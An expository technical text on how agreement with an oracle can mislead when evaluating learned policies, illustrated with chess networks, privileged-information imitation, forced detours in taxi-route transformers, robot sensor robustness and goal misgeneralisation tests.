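Chess studies often report three measures: how often a network picks the engine's best move, how many puzzles it solves, and how well it plays whole games. Ruoss and colleagues trained one network to clone Stockfish's best move and another to predict the values of positions, both described earlier, and a third to predict the values of moves.

| Learned to predict | Best move chosen | Puzzles solved |
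|---|---|---|
| The best move | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| Values of positions | 58.5% | 77.5% |
| Values of moves | 63.0% | 83.3% |

The first two networks chose the best move about equally often, but the second's puzzle success rate was 12 percentage points higher. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move of the solution is right, and usually only one move works. Ordinary positions often have several good moves, so many of a network's disagreements with Stockfish there are harmless.

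Puzzles don't measure playing strength reliably, either. The next table compares three networks from the main experiment of the same 2024 study with two from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learns from games against itself. None of the five networks searched ahead through long sequences of moves.

| Network | Puzzles solved | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | 88.9% | 2025 |
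| Ruoss and colleagues, 136 million | 94.5% | 2259 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela, network that proposes moves | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela, network that values positions | 95.9% | 2418 |

Within the first family, puzzle accuracy and rating rise together, as action error and success did within each family of robot policies. The relationship does not hold between families. The first family's smallest network and Leela's move network solve almost the same share of puzzles, but Leela's is rated 267 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 82% against the other. Some of this gap may arise because Leela's networks also receive earlier positions, which helps them avoid draws by repetition.

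In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (August 2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski found an even clearer separation between puzzle accuracy and playing strength. They started from a strong Leela network trained to imitate search results, then trained it further through self-play in eight variants. The variant that solved the most puzzles raised its accuracy from 93.85% to 94.90% on a set of 100,000, but its rating changed by −5.8 ± 8.3 points. Another variant solved slightly fewer puzzles (94.72%) and gained 16.6 points.

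The result would have been the same with an exact oracle. Some of the puzzles were forced checkmates, whose solutions are proven, and the test accepted every move that kept the forced mate. On mates in four moves, the best puzzle solver improved from 77.2% to 81.6%, but again did not become a stronger player.

As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same starting network directly on puzzle solutions, by ordinary imitation. It solved 96.8% of new puzzles, more than any other version, but lost about 258 rating points. Against the original network it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730. They attribute the weaker play to the choice of training positions. Every puzzle contains a winning combination, but most positions in a game do not, and training on puzzles supplies no labels for those. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the result that accuracy rose on new puzzles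 while play in whole games got worse. Grading moves in positions from the network's own games would be a better way to predict playing strength.

How a policy turns its probabilities into actions matters as well. Miłosz and colleagues also held a tournament in which the networks drew their moves at random from those probabilities. They entered the original network twice, once unchanged and once with a rule that concentrates the probability on its preferred moves, especially when the result of the game is nearly certain. The rule never changes which move is most probable, so both versions have the same agreement rate when measured by their top choice alone. The version with the rule was rated 361 points higher.

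## When is the oracle's best action wrong for the learner?

Even if an oracle's values are correct, its best action can be a mistake for the imitator. The oracle may use information that the imitator cannot observe, or its values may hold only if later play is more reliable than the imitator can manage.

### Two doors and a sign

A player faces two closed doors. Opening the safe one earns 100 points, and opening the other earns nothing. Each door is safe half the time, and a sign around the corner shows which one it is. The player loses 1 point for reading the sign. The oracle computes its values from the full state, which includes which door is safe, so it opens that door without reading the sign. An oracle that uses information the imitator cannot observe is a *privileged oracle*.

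An imitator that has not read the sign cannot tell which door is safe. Half of the labels are for the left door and half are for the right, so the best fit under log loss is to choose each door with 50% probability. The imitator then earns 50 points on average. It would earn 99 by reading the sign first, but reading the sign is never the labeled action. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) use the same numbers in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* for the classic "tiger problem", in which the player can listen for a tiger behind one of the doors.

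| Policy | Average reward | Agreement with the oracle | Regret per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a door | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Read the sign, then open the safe door | 99 | 50% | 1 |

The guesser makes one decision per run and matches the oracle half the time. The reader makes two decisions and matches the oracle only on the second. Both therefore have an agreement rate of 50%, and if we graded only the first decision, the guesser would lead by 50% to 0%. Regret still ranks them correctly, because the performance difference lemma holds whatever the policy can see. A privileged oracle can therefore be useful for grading rollouts even when it is a bad source of training labels.

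*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *imitation gap* for the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy a student learns from it. The guesser earns 50 points less than the oracle. One of these points is the information penalty that Ouerdane and colleagues separate from learning error in their benchmark. The guesser loses the other 49 by copying the oracle.

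### What copying a privileged oracle amounts to

Weihs and colleagues prove that the best imitator under log loss averages the teacher's probabilities over all the states that look the same to it:

π(a|o) = the average of π_teacher(a|s) over all states s with observation o

They illustrate this with a corridor. The goal is ten cells to the left or right, and the walker sees only one cell ahead. Its best plan is to walk towards one end and turn back if the goal is not there, which takes 19 moves on average. An oracle that sees the goal walks straight to it. If we label the imitator's own walks with the oracle's actions, as DAgger does, "left" and "right" are equally common until an end comes into view, so the imitator learns to wander at random until then. It needs 91 moves on average.

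The result is different if the labels are values instead of actions. Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Gather Information via Imitation*, trained robots to explore unknown places by copying a *clairvoyant oracle*, which knows the whole map during training. To analyse such training, Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, introduced a *hallucinating oracle*. It works out how likely each map is, given what the robot has observed so far, and averages the clairvoyant oracle's values:

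Q_h(history,a) = Σ P(s|history) · Q*(s,a)

Learning from the clairvoyant oracle's values provably amounts to imitating the hallucinating oracle, which has no more information than the robot. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) points out that this is the same as QMDP, an older approximation that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. QMDP often works well, but it places no value on gathering information.

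Arora and colleagues conclude that a player who uses such a method will open a door without listening, but their formula gives a different answer. Opening either door is worth 50 on average, while listening is worth −1 + 100 = 99, because the formula assumes that the player will know the safe door afterwards. The player therefore listens, which is correct, but only because of that mistaken assumption. If we add the option of waiting at a penalty of 0.5 points, waiting is worth 99.5, and the player waits forever. Their conclusion does hold for their other example, a drone looking for a car. Climbing to see the whole area carries a larger penalty than flying to a neighbouring cell, so the method gives the drone no reason to climb.

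Similar problems arise when a language model learns from a teacher that sees the reference solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the training loss cannot fall below the amount of hidden information that the teacher's choices reveal. In the two-door example, this minimum is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the log loss stays high where the oracle always has a single best action, the learner may lack information that the oracle has, or its network may be too small.

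*PAST* (2026) proves that a perfect teacher may teach nothing. Suppose a student writes ten binary digits at random, and an answer is correct if all ten are the same. The teacher sees the student's finished answer and repeats its last digit ten times, so the teacher's answer is always correct. But the student chooses the earlier digits before it writes the last one, so the teacher's choices look random to it. Since the student already chooses at random, training changes nothing. It still succeeds once in 512 attempts, although it could succeed every time by writing only zeros.

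The hidden information can also be about the future. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) includes a patient-scheduling example in which one expert knows who will arrive later and almost never rejects a top-priority patient. A learner without this knowledge cannot reproduce the expert's decisions, however well it is trained.

### When a privileged expert is still worth copying

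Privileged experts are common in robotics, and they often work well because a few observations reveal most of what matters. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, compared DAgger with reinforcement learning on three simulated walking tasks. The expert saw the full state, but the learners saw only the last few frames. DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and took less time when there was no noise in the motors, but reinforcement learning did better when the researchers added higher levels of noise to every action.

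Their theory suggests why. Suppose each observation is misleading with probability δ. If the environment is deterministic, the learner can combine observations over time to work out the state more and more precisely. An ideal imitator's loss is then proportional to δ, however long the run. If chance keeps changing the state, old observations become useless, and in the worst case the difference between the expert's and the imitator's runs grows with δ times the number of steps.

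### Adding a reward

ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, switches between imitation and reinforcement learning depending on the state. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation and measures that policy's distance d from the teacher. The training loss in each state is then

w · imitation loss + (1 − w) · reinforcement-learning loss, with w = e^(−αd)

where α is a constant. In front of the two doors, the auxiliary policy can only guess, so d = ln 2. With α = 5, imitation gets a weight of only 3%, and the learner can discover from the reward that reading pays. Once it has read the sign, the auxiliary policy can match the teacher, and w is close to 1.

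Weihs and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the problem. One door has a combination lock and gives 1 point. Of the others, one gives 2 points and the rest subtract 2, and only the teacher can tell which is which. Imitation averaged −0.59 points. Reinforcement learning scored 0 because it never found the code. ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible result without the teacher's information.

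In a realistic simulator where a robot had to reach a given point, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of runs, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. In an object-search task, ADVISOR was far ahead after a tenth of the training, but reinforcement learning finished slightly higher (31.6% against 29.9%). *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman et al., 2023) also uses rewards from the environment where following the expert is not enough.

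A simple penalty may be enough when a full reward is hard to define. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated cars on recordings of human drivers while restricting what the cars could see, then added a small penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. For a car that saw only a cone reaching four metres ahead, the penalty reduced the share of time steps spent in a collision from 5.7% to 3.7%, although the car's path moved further from the human driver's. Imitating the expert more closely would have been the wrong goal for this car. But the penalty also reduced collisions slightly for cars that saw the whole recorded scene, so some of its benefit may have little to do with hidden information.

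### Giving the oracle less information

Another remedy is to change the expert. In the driving simulator CARLA, a standard expert program braked for pedestrians outside the view of the student's cameras. It also had the exact speed of every vehicle, so it could drive with safety margins too small for a student that has to estimate those speeds. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) restricted the expert to road users and traffic lights in the camera's view. It also made the expert slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room when turning across traffic.

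The same student network, trained on the same amount of data, then improved from 22.5 to 34.1 points out of 100 on routes of about two kilometres, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on much shorter routes. The expert's own score hardly changed on either benchmark, so the student improved without a better driver to copy. The new expert both saw less and drove more cautiously, and the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. The adjustments were also specific to driving and to an expert built from hand-written rules.

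Giving the student more information can also help. When Nguyen and colleagues showed an improved student three points along its route instead of one, its score rose from 40.7 to 42.1 on the long routes and from 87.3 to 89.3 on the short ones.

Limiting the expert too much would make it a worse driver. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), a paper on language-model agents, proposes a compromise in which the expert stays as close as possible to the privileged one without departing too far from what an expert without the extra information would do.

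More recent work still uses privileged teachers. *OPTED* (2026) improves a driving policy, the student, by having a teacher with full information label the states the student reaches. On one data set, the student matched the teacher's performance with about a thousandth of the episodes that reinforcement learning needed. The paper leaves the difference between the teacher's and the student's information to future work.

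### A short route along a cliff

An oracle can also give the wrong label even when nothing is hidden from the learner. Suppose a walker at a fork can take a 10-step route along a cliff or a 14-step route away from it. The reward is 1 minus 0.01 per step for reaching the goal and 0 for falling. If the walker never slips, the short route earns 0.90 and the safe one 0.86, so the oracle labels the short route optimal and gives the safe one a regret of 0.04.

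Now suppose the walker has a 5% chance of falling at each step of the short route. It arrives with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the route is worth only 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 0.54. Following the oracle's label at the fork is therefore worth 0.32 less than taking the safe route. Even a walker with a 0.5% chance of falling at each step should take the safe route, because the short one is then worth 0.856.

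The oracle's label at the fork is wrong for the learner because Q* assumes optimal play after the current action. Ross and Bagnell's narrow road has much the same problem. The agreement rate is also misleading here. A walker that takes the safe route without a mistake disagrees with the oracle only at the fork, and it succeeds because of that disagreement.

### Labels for an executor that slips

If the slips come from wind or a worn motor, they belong in the environment's transition probabilities, and an oracle that omits them has solved the wrong environment. If they come from the policy itself, we need a model of its errors. Let e(b|s,a) be the probability that the executor does b when it means to do a. The optimal values for this executor are then

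Q_e(s,a) = Σ e(b|s,a) · [r(s,b) + Σ p(s′|s,b) · V_e(s′)]

V_e(s) = the maximum of Q_e(s,a) over all actions a

The outer sum runs over the actions b that the executor may actually perform. Value iteration solves these equations as it solves the original ones. In the cliff example, the payment depends on the number of steps taken, so the state has to include that number. At the fork, the values are now 0.54 and 0.86, and the label changes to the safe route.

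Estimating e is hard because a neural network has no separate intention to compare with its action. A more direct method is to start the imitator at the fork, force it to take one route, let it finish the run by itself, and average the results. With 100 runs, the estimate for the short route would typically be off by about 0.04, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.32.

These labels apply only to the current imitator. If training lowers its risk of a fall to less than about 0.45% per step, the short route becomes the better choice, so we have to recompute the labels after each round. The labels can also prevent this improvement, because an imitator that always avoids the cliff gets no practice near it.

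An expert trained with the same amount of motor noise as the environment may not give the best labels if the learner sees less than the expert. Song and colleagues trained experts with different amounts of motor noise and had students copy them in an environment with a fixed amount. The best expert to copy was one trained with more noise than the environment had, but this advantage disappeared when the environment had no noise. Experts trained with more noise probably act more alike in similar states, so a student that confuses two of these states loses less.

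### What a correctly specified oracle costs

Defenders of oracles can reply that both examples use the wrong one. An oracle restricted to the imitator's information and adjusted for its slips would choose the sign and the safe route, and full agreement would again be the right target. For the two doors, such an oracle is easy to compute. Its state is the *belief* b, the probability that the left door is safe, and the optimal value is

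V(b) = the maximum of 100·b, 100·(1 − b) and 99

The oracle opens a door if it is at least 99% likely to be safe, and otherwise reads the sign.

The reply is correct, but larger problems quickly become too hard to compute. There are about 558 million 5×5 mazes without loops, and the belief of a walker that sees only its surroundings assigns a probability to each. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* notes that finding the optimal policy for such problems is PSPACE-complete with a fixed number of steps, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. With unlimited steps, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. One approximation, from *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024), estimates the cost of long sequences of information-gathering actions. It takes more computation than QMDP but helps in tasks that require many such actions.

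A correct specification also requires knowing how likely each hidden state is at the start, what the imitator can sense, and how much it remembers. An oracle that uses the entire history still has privileged information compared with a network that sees only the last three frames. Evaluators should say which of these assumptions their labels rely on, just as they should say whether they reward any win or only the quickest one.

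Adjusting the oracle for slips also makes agreement rates harder to compare, because each policy gets its own labels. A walker with a 0.1% risk of falling per step should take the cliff route, and one with a 5% risk should take the safe route. Both can agree fully with their own oracles at the fork, although the first earns an average reward of 0.89 and the second 0.86. Ranking the two therefore requires comparing their rewards.

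## When does near-perfect agreement hide a lack of robustness?

Even a correctly specified oracle grades a policy only in the states that someone tests. A policy is *robust* to a change if it still performs well after it, so a claim of robustness has to name the change. Six kinds are common:

| What changes | Example | Do the oracle's labels still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | The walker begins in a room the expert never entered | Yes, if the oracle covers that room |
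| Forced detour | Something overrides one of the policy's moves | Yes, if the oracle covers the states after it |
| Opponent | The other player tries unusual replies | Yes, if the oracle covers the resulting positions |
| Observations | A sensor is off by a centimetre | Yes, but the policy sees something else |
| Layout | A wall moves | No, the oracle has to solve the new maze |
| Goal | The target moves | No, the oracle has to solve the new task |

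Average agreement over ordinary states is a poor measure of how a policy handles any of these changes, because few or none of those states occur after a change. The Chomp agent is a mild example, since it played complete games flawlessly but erred in 6 of 35 random positions.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives an extreme example that concerns legal moves instead of optimal ones. In its variant of Connect Four, players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is already full.

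### Taxi routes with forced detours

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to continue routes through Manhattan turn by turn. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a start, a destination and the turns between them. One network learned from shortest paths. Another learned from "noisy" shortest paths, for which the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks.

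The first network produced the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones, either random or ranked lowest by the network, that kept the destination within reach. The table shows the share of routes that were legal all the way to the destination, by the probability of a detour at each turn.

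| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths | lowest-ranked | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | lowest-ranked | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | lowest-ranked | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

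The shortest paths in the training data average about 38 turns. If the test routes were about as long, a detour probability of 1% put at least one detour in roughly a third of them. The share of valid routes fell by about the same amount, so a single detour probably made most of the affected routes invalid.

The comparison between the networks is not entirely fair, because the one trained on random walks had 31 times as many training routes and 17 times as many parameters as the one trained on shortest paths. But the network trained on noisy shortest paths was as large as the random-walk network and had 31 million training routes, and its performance collapsed too. So the kind of route seems to matter more than the size of the network or the amount of data. The test accepts any legal route of under 100 turns, however roundabout, and a network trained on random walks does not learn to take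 short ones.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. When they forced detours, a network trained on championship games failed immediately, while one trained on artificially generated games still made legal moves almost every time.

### Why optimal demonstrations rarely show a recovery

In the open 5×5 grid, one optimal demonstration visits 8 of the 24 cells where the agent must choose an action. Together, the 70 shortest paths cover every cell, but none includes a move up or left, so none shows what happens after a mistake.

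This gap is harmless for a policy that receives its current cell as input, but the taxi networks must infer their intersection from the start and the turns so far. Shortest-path data never includes a wrong turn, so a way of tracking position that works only on direct routes fits the training data perfectly.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found evidence for this in the networks' internal activity. They could read off the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, but for only 12.7% in the shortest-path network. The shortest-path network did represent the direction of the destination, which may be most of what it needs when no detours are forced on it. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the harshest test, with lowest-ranked detours at 75% of turns, the random-walk network succeeded on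 63.1% of routes, the noisy-shortest-path network on 0.2% and the shortest-path network on 0%.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes, found impossible streets in it, and concluded that the network was far from having learned the real map. Beckmann and colleagues disagree. They found an accurate map inside the network and traced the errors to moments when it loses track of its position, mostly after at least 60 turns with at least 20 still to go. Such states make up 0.1% of those in ordinary training routes but 5.4% in a test with distant destinations. Strengthening the internal signal for the correct position raised success in the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. So even random walks leave some states rarely covered in training, and a test has to reach those states to find the failures.

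Ordinary tests can also miss large differences between networks trained on the same routes. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on the random walks for six passes instead of one. On ordinary routes, all of them predicted a legal turn essentially 100% of the time. With random detours at 75% of turns, a standard transformer produced valid routes 85% of the time. Two other networks, one also trained to predict its own next internal state and one trained to predict several turns ahead, did so 95% of the time.

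### One defender or every defence

Random detours may miss a policy's weakest points, but an opponent can look for them. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, November 2026) tested networks whose weights, like those of Gross's taxi networks, were written by language models. One, written by Claude Opus 5, plays the chess endgame of king and rook against king. It mated one particular defender from 61.79% of positions, but it could force mate against every possible defence from only 8.66% of the 175,168 legal positions.

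Garrido Merchán warns that the two percentages use different notions of an opponent and are not directly comparable. He also describes the single defender as "search-based" in the text and as "optimal" in a table. Still, a network that beats every defence from a position also beats this defender from there. If both percentages cover the same positions, the network beats this defender from thousands of positions where it would fail against another.

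We can compute the worst case by retrograde analysis, with the policy's moves fixed so that only the defender has choices. We mark every position in which the policy's move gives checkmate, then keep adding positions in which every legal reply to the policy's move leads to a marked one. The policy can force mate from exactly the marked positions. The unmarked ones include those where it loses the rook and those where the defending king can avoid mate forever. An average-case test considers a typical reply instead of every legal one. If one reply in ten saves the defender, a defender who moves at random loses 90% of the time, but the position stays unmarked.

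Even an optimal defender can fail to expose a policy's weakness, because it picks the reply that delays mate longest against perfect play. Suppose one reply allows mate in ten moves and another allows mate in six. The optimal defender chooses the first. If the policy plays the ten-move mate correctly but would lose its rook after the other reply, it wins and its weakness stays hidden. A defender who knew the policy would choose the second reply.

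Tests of single moves can hide even more. One of the study's main networks, all written by Claude Sonnet 5, plays king and queen against king. It found a mate in one in all 2,448 positions that have one, so an evaluator who tested only those positions would have recorded perfect agreement. Across all positions, only 39% of its moves shortened the forced mate. It won just 9% of 3,000 games against an opponent who always chose the reply worst for the network.

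Testing particular types of position can expose a weakness without any opponent. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a strong self-play network from Leela Chess Zero. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some intermediate stage of the network's computation but not in its final output. In 87% of them, the solution involved giving up material. Sandmann and colleagues believe that a learned preference for safe moves overrode the solution, and weakening that preference recovered the right move in 72% of the puzzles. Because they selected puzzles where this failure occurred, the collection doesn't show how common it is, but it is a good reason to report agreement separately for positions that require a sacrifice.

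### A robot policy that discounts its sensor

A policy can look robust on recorded states because its actions depend little on a sensor. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, used 200 human demonstrations to train simulated robot arms to pick up a can. He added random errors to the can's recorded position during training, a common way to make a policy less sensitive to inaccurate sensors. He then shifted the position reading by 5 mm in each direction on recorded states and measured how much the policy's action changed, compared with that of a policy trained without the added errors. The table shows the results for diffusion policies. Success is the share of rollouts in which the arm completed the task with error-free readings.

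| Typical error added in training | Response to a shifted reading | Success |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 6 mm | 53% | 88% |
| 9 mm | 35% | 76% |
| 12 mm | 25% | 65% |
| 18 mm | 14% | 38% |
| 24 mm | 9% | 22% |

The policy in the last row failed most often when it controlled the arm, even though it looks by far the most robust on recorded states, where a wrong reading hardly affects its actions.

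The explanation begins with the demonstrator, who could see the can and steered towards it. In the recordings, the position of the robot's hand therefore gives away roughly where the can is. A policy can combine this clue with the reading and give more weight to whichever is more accurate:

response = V / (V + s²)

Here s is the typical error of the reading, and V is the square of the typical error in the policy's guess from the hand's position. These policies behave as if that guess were off by about 7 mm, so V is about 49 mm². With s = 24 mm, the formula gives 49 / (49 + 576), or about 8%, close to the measured 9%.

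In a rollout, the policy steers the hand, so the hand's position shows only where the policy was already heading. Malili tested this by shifting the reading by 10 mm for a whole run. He compared 15 policies, including some with a simpler network and some trained on a second task. All 15 followed the false reading more than they had on recorded states, and 8 followed it fully. A competent policy can hardly avoid following it, because the policy is supposed to follow the can, and until the hand touches the can, a constant error in the reading looks exactly like a can in a different place.

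With random 12 mm errors in the readings, too, no group of diffusion policies trained with errors did better on average than the policies trained without them. The simpler networks did benefit from training with errors on one of the two tasks, so the result depends on the type of policy. The study cannot separate the effect of the weak response from that of the training errors that produced it, because the two change together. It also used only simulation, with two training runs per setting.

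### Two goals that call for the same actions

Perfect agreement can also fail to show which goal a policy pursues. If two goals require the same actions in every tested state, a policy that pursues either one gets the same score.

The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where a policy keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Imitation carries the same risk, because if the coin is always at the end of the level, demonstrations of someone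 fetching it also fit the goal of reaching the end.

Success rates can hide the problem even after the coin moves. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, close to a baseline agent's 55.5%. It collected coins that happened to be in its way but kept running past others. A low success rate would not have identified the agent's goal either. In Labyrinth, success fell to 0% when the start and goal both moved, which does not show whether the imitators were heading for the old goal or were lost.

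A little variety in training can be enough to teach an agent the right goal. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also collected coins in the rest of it.

### Finding states where the goals conflict

We can use an oracle to find the states that distinguish two goals. We compute the set of optimal actions in every state for each goal, and keep the states where the two sets have no action in common.

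For example, suppose the demonstrations in the open 5×5 grid always had a piece of cheese in the bottom-right corner. We want to know whether the imitator heads for the cheese or for the corner, so we move the cheese to the centre. Leaving out the two target cells, 23 cells remain:

| Optimal actions for the two goals | Cells | Highest possible agreement of a corner-seeker with the cheese oracle |
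|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4 | 100% |
| Different, with one in common | 12 | 100% |
| Nothing in common | 7 | 0% |

An imitator that ignores the cheese can still agree with the cheese oracle in 16 of the 23 cells, or 70%. It scores zero in the seven conflict cells, which are the ones below or to the right of the cheese. If we test only the four cells nearest the top-left corner, it scores 100% even though the cheese has moved.

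A rollout from the top-left corner is less informative, because an imitator that heads for the bottom-right corner can walk over the cheese by accident. If it chooses between down and right with equal probability, this happens 37.5% of the time, much as the CoinRun agents picked up coins on their way.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows why rare conflicts between the intended goal and a wrong one are easy to overlook. Suppose the reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in one level in 1,000. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing in the other 999 levels and at most 1 in the conflict level, so its average loss is at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may therefore produce this policy. A limit on the *largest* loss in any level rules the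 policy out if its loss in the conflict level exceeds that limit. The same limit also bounds the average loss, however often each level occurs in later use.

The experiments used three games in which a mouse moves through a maze. With ordinary reinforcement learning on random levels, the mouse learned the wrong goal in two of the games unless the right and wrong goals conflicted in about 10% of the training levels. In the third game, about 1% was enough. Other training methods searched for levels with high regret and used them more often. The most flexible of these, with an exact oracle to compute the regret, did well in all three games even when the goals conflicted in only one level in 100,000.

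Without an oracle, a program has to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's best result so far. If the agent has never done well in a level, its low reward there looks like the best possible one, so the estimated regret is small. In a game with keys and chests, this made the most flexible method do worse than ordinary training. An evaluator without an oracle would underestimate regret in the same way.

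Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show how to present such a test as a map. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting cell fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and mapped those where the mouse still earned its reward. The map shows how far from the corner the cheese can be while the policy still finds it.

This method can only distinguish between goals that someone has thought of. An imitator that passes in all seven conflict cells is not heading for the corner, but it may be heading for the nearest yellow object instead of the intended goal. Testing for that would require a grid with another yellow object in it.

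### What a complete test can certify

These failures are a reason to distrust averages over ordinary states more than agreement itself. Agreement can prove that a policy is robust to a change if the test covers every state that the change can lead to.

The argument holds only if there is a set of states that the policy cannot leave, whatever it does and whichever covered changes occur. If the policy acts optimally in every state of this set, a detour or an unexpected reply only moves it to another state where it acts optimally. The labels must penalise delay, or the policy could go round in circles. Full agreement is not essential if we also know the regrets. If none of the policy's actions in these states has a regret above ε, the performance difference lemma limits its loss over the next H steps to εH.

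Garrido Merchán's study includes a network that meets this standard. Claude Opus 5 also wrote a version of the rook endgame that stores the right move for every position and forces mate from all 175,168 positions in at most 16 moves, whatever the defender does. A program took about 100 seconds to check another network, for Connect Four on a small board, against every possible reply in all 104,399 positions that require a move.

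However, the test must cover every case. The repaired taxi network chose optimal actions in 98.4% of states but never met its safety requirement. An adversarial search can replace an exhaustive test only if it is guaranteed to find a mistake whenever one exists. Otherwise, it can prove that a policy has a weakness but not that the policy is robust.

What counts as a state also depends on the policy's input. Manhattan has about 21 million combinations of intersection and destination. A policy that takes only those two things as input could be tested on all of them in about 35 minutes at 10,000 per second. The networks of Vafa and colleagues take the entire route so far as input. With just over two streets leaving the average intersection, there are roughly 20 trillion routes of 40 turns from a single starting point, too many to test. It is still possible to compare pairs of routes that end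 at the same intersection with the same destination, since the same continuations are legal after both. By this measure, the random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1 and the shortest-path network 0.10.

Sensor errors are even harder to test, because a reading can be wrong by any amount. Testing a grid of values leaves the values in between unchecked, unless we can also prove that the policy's action changes little from one grid value to the next.

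A policy that acts optimally in all 21 million Manhattan states may still try to drive down a closed street if the layout changes. There are 9,846 ways to close a single street, so testing the policy under every such closure would mean checking about 200 billion states.
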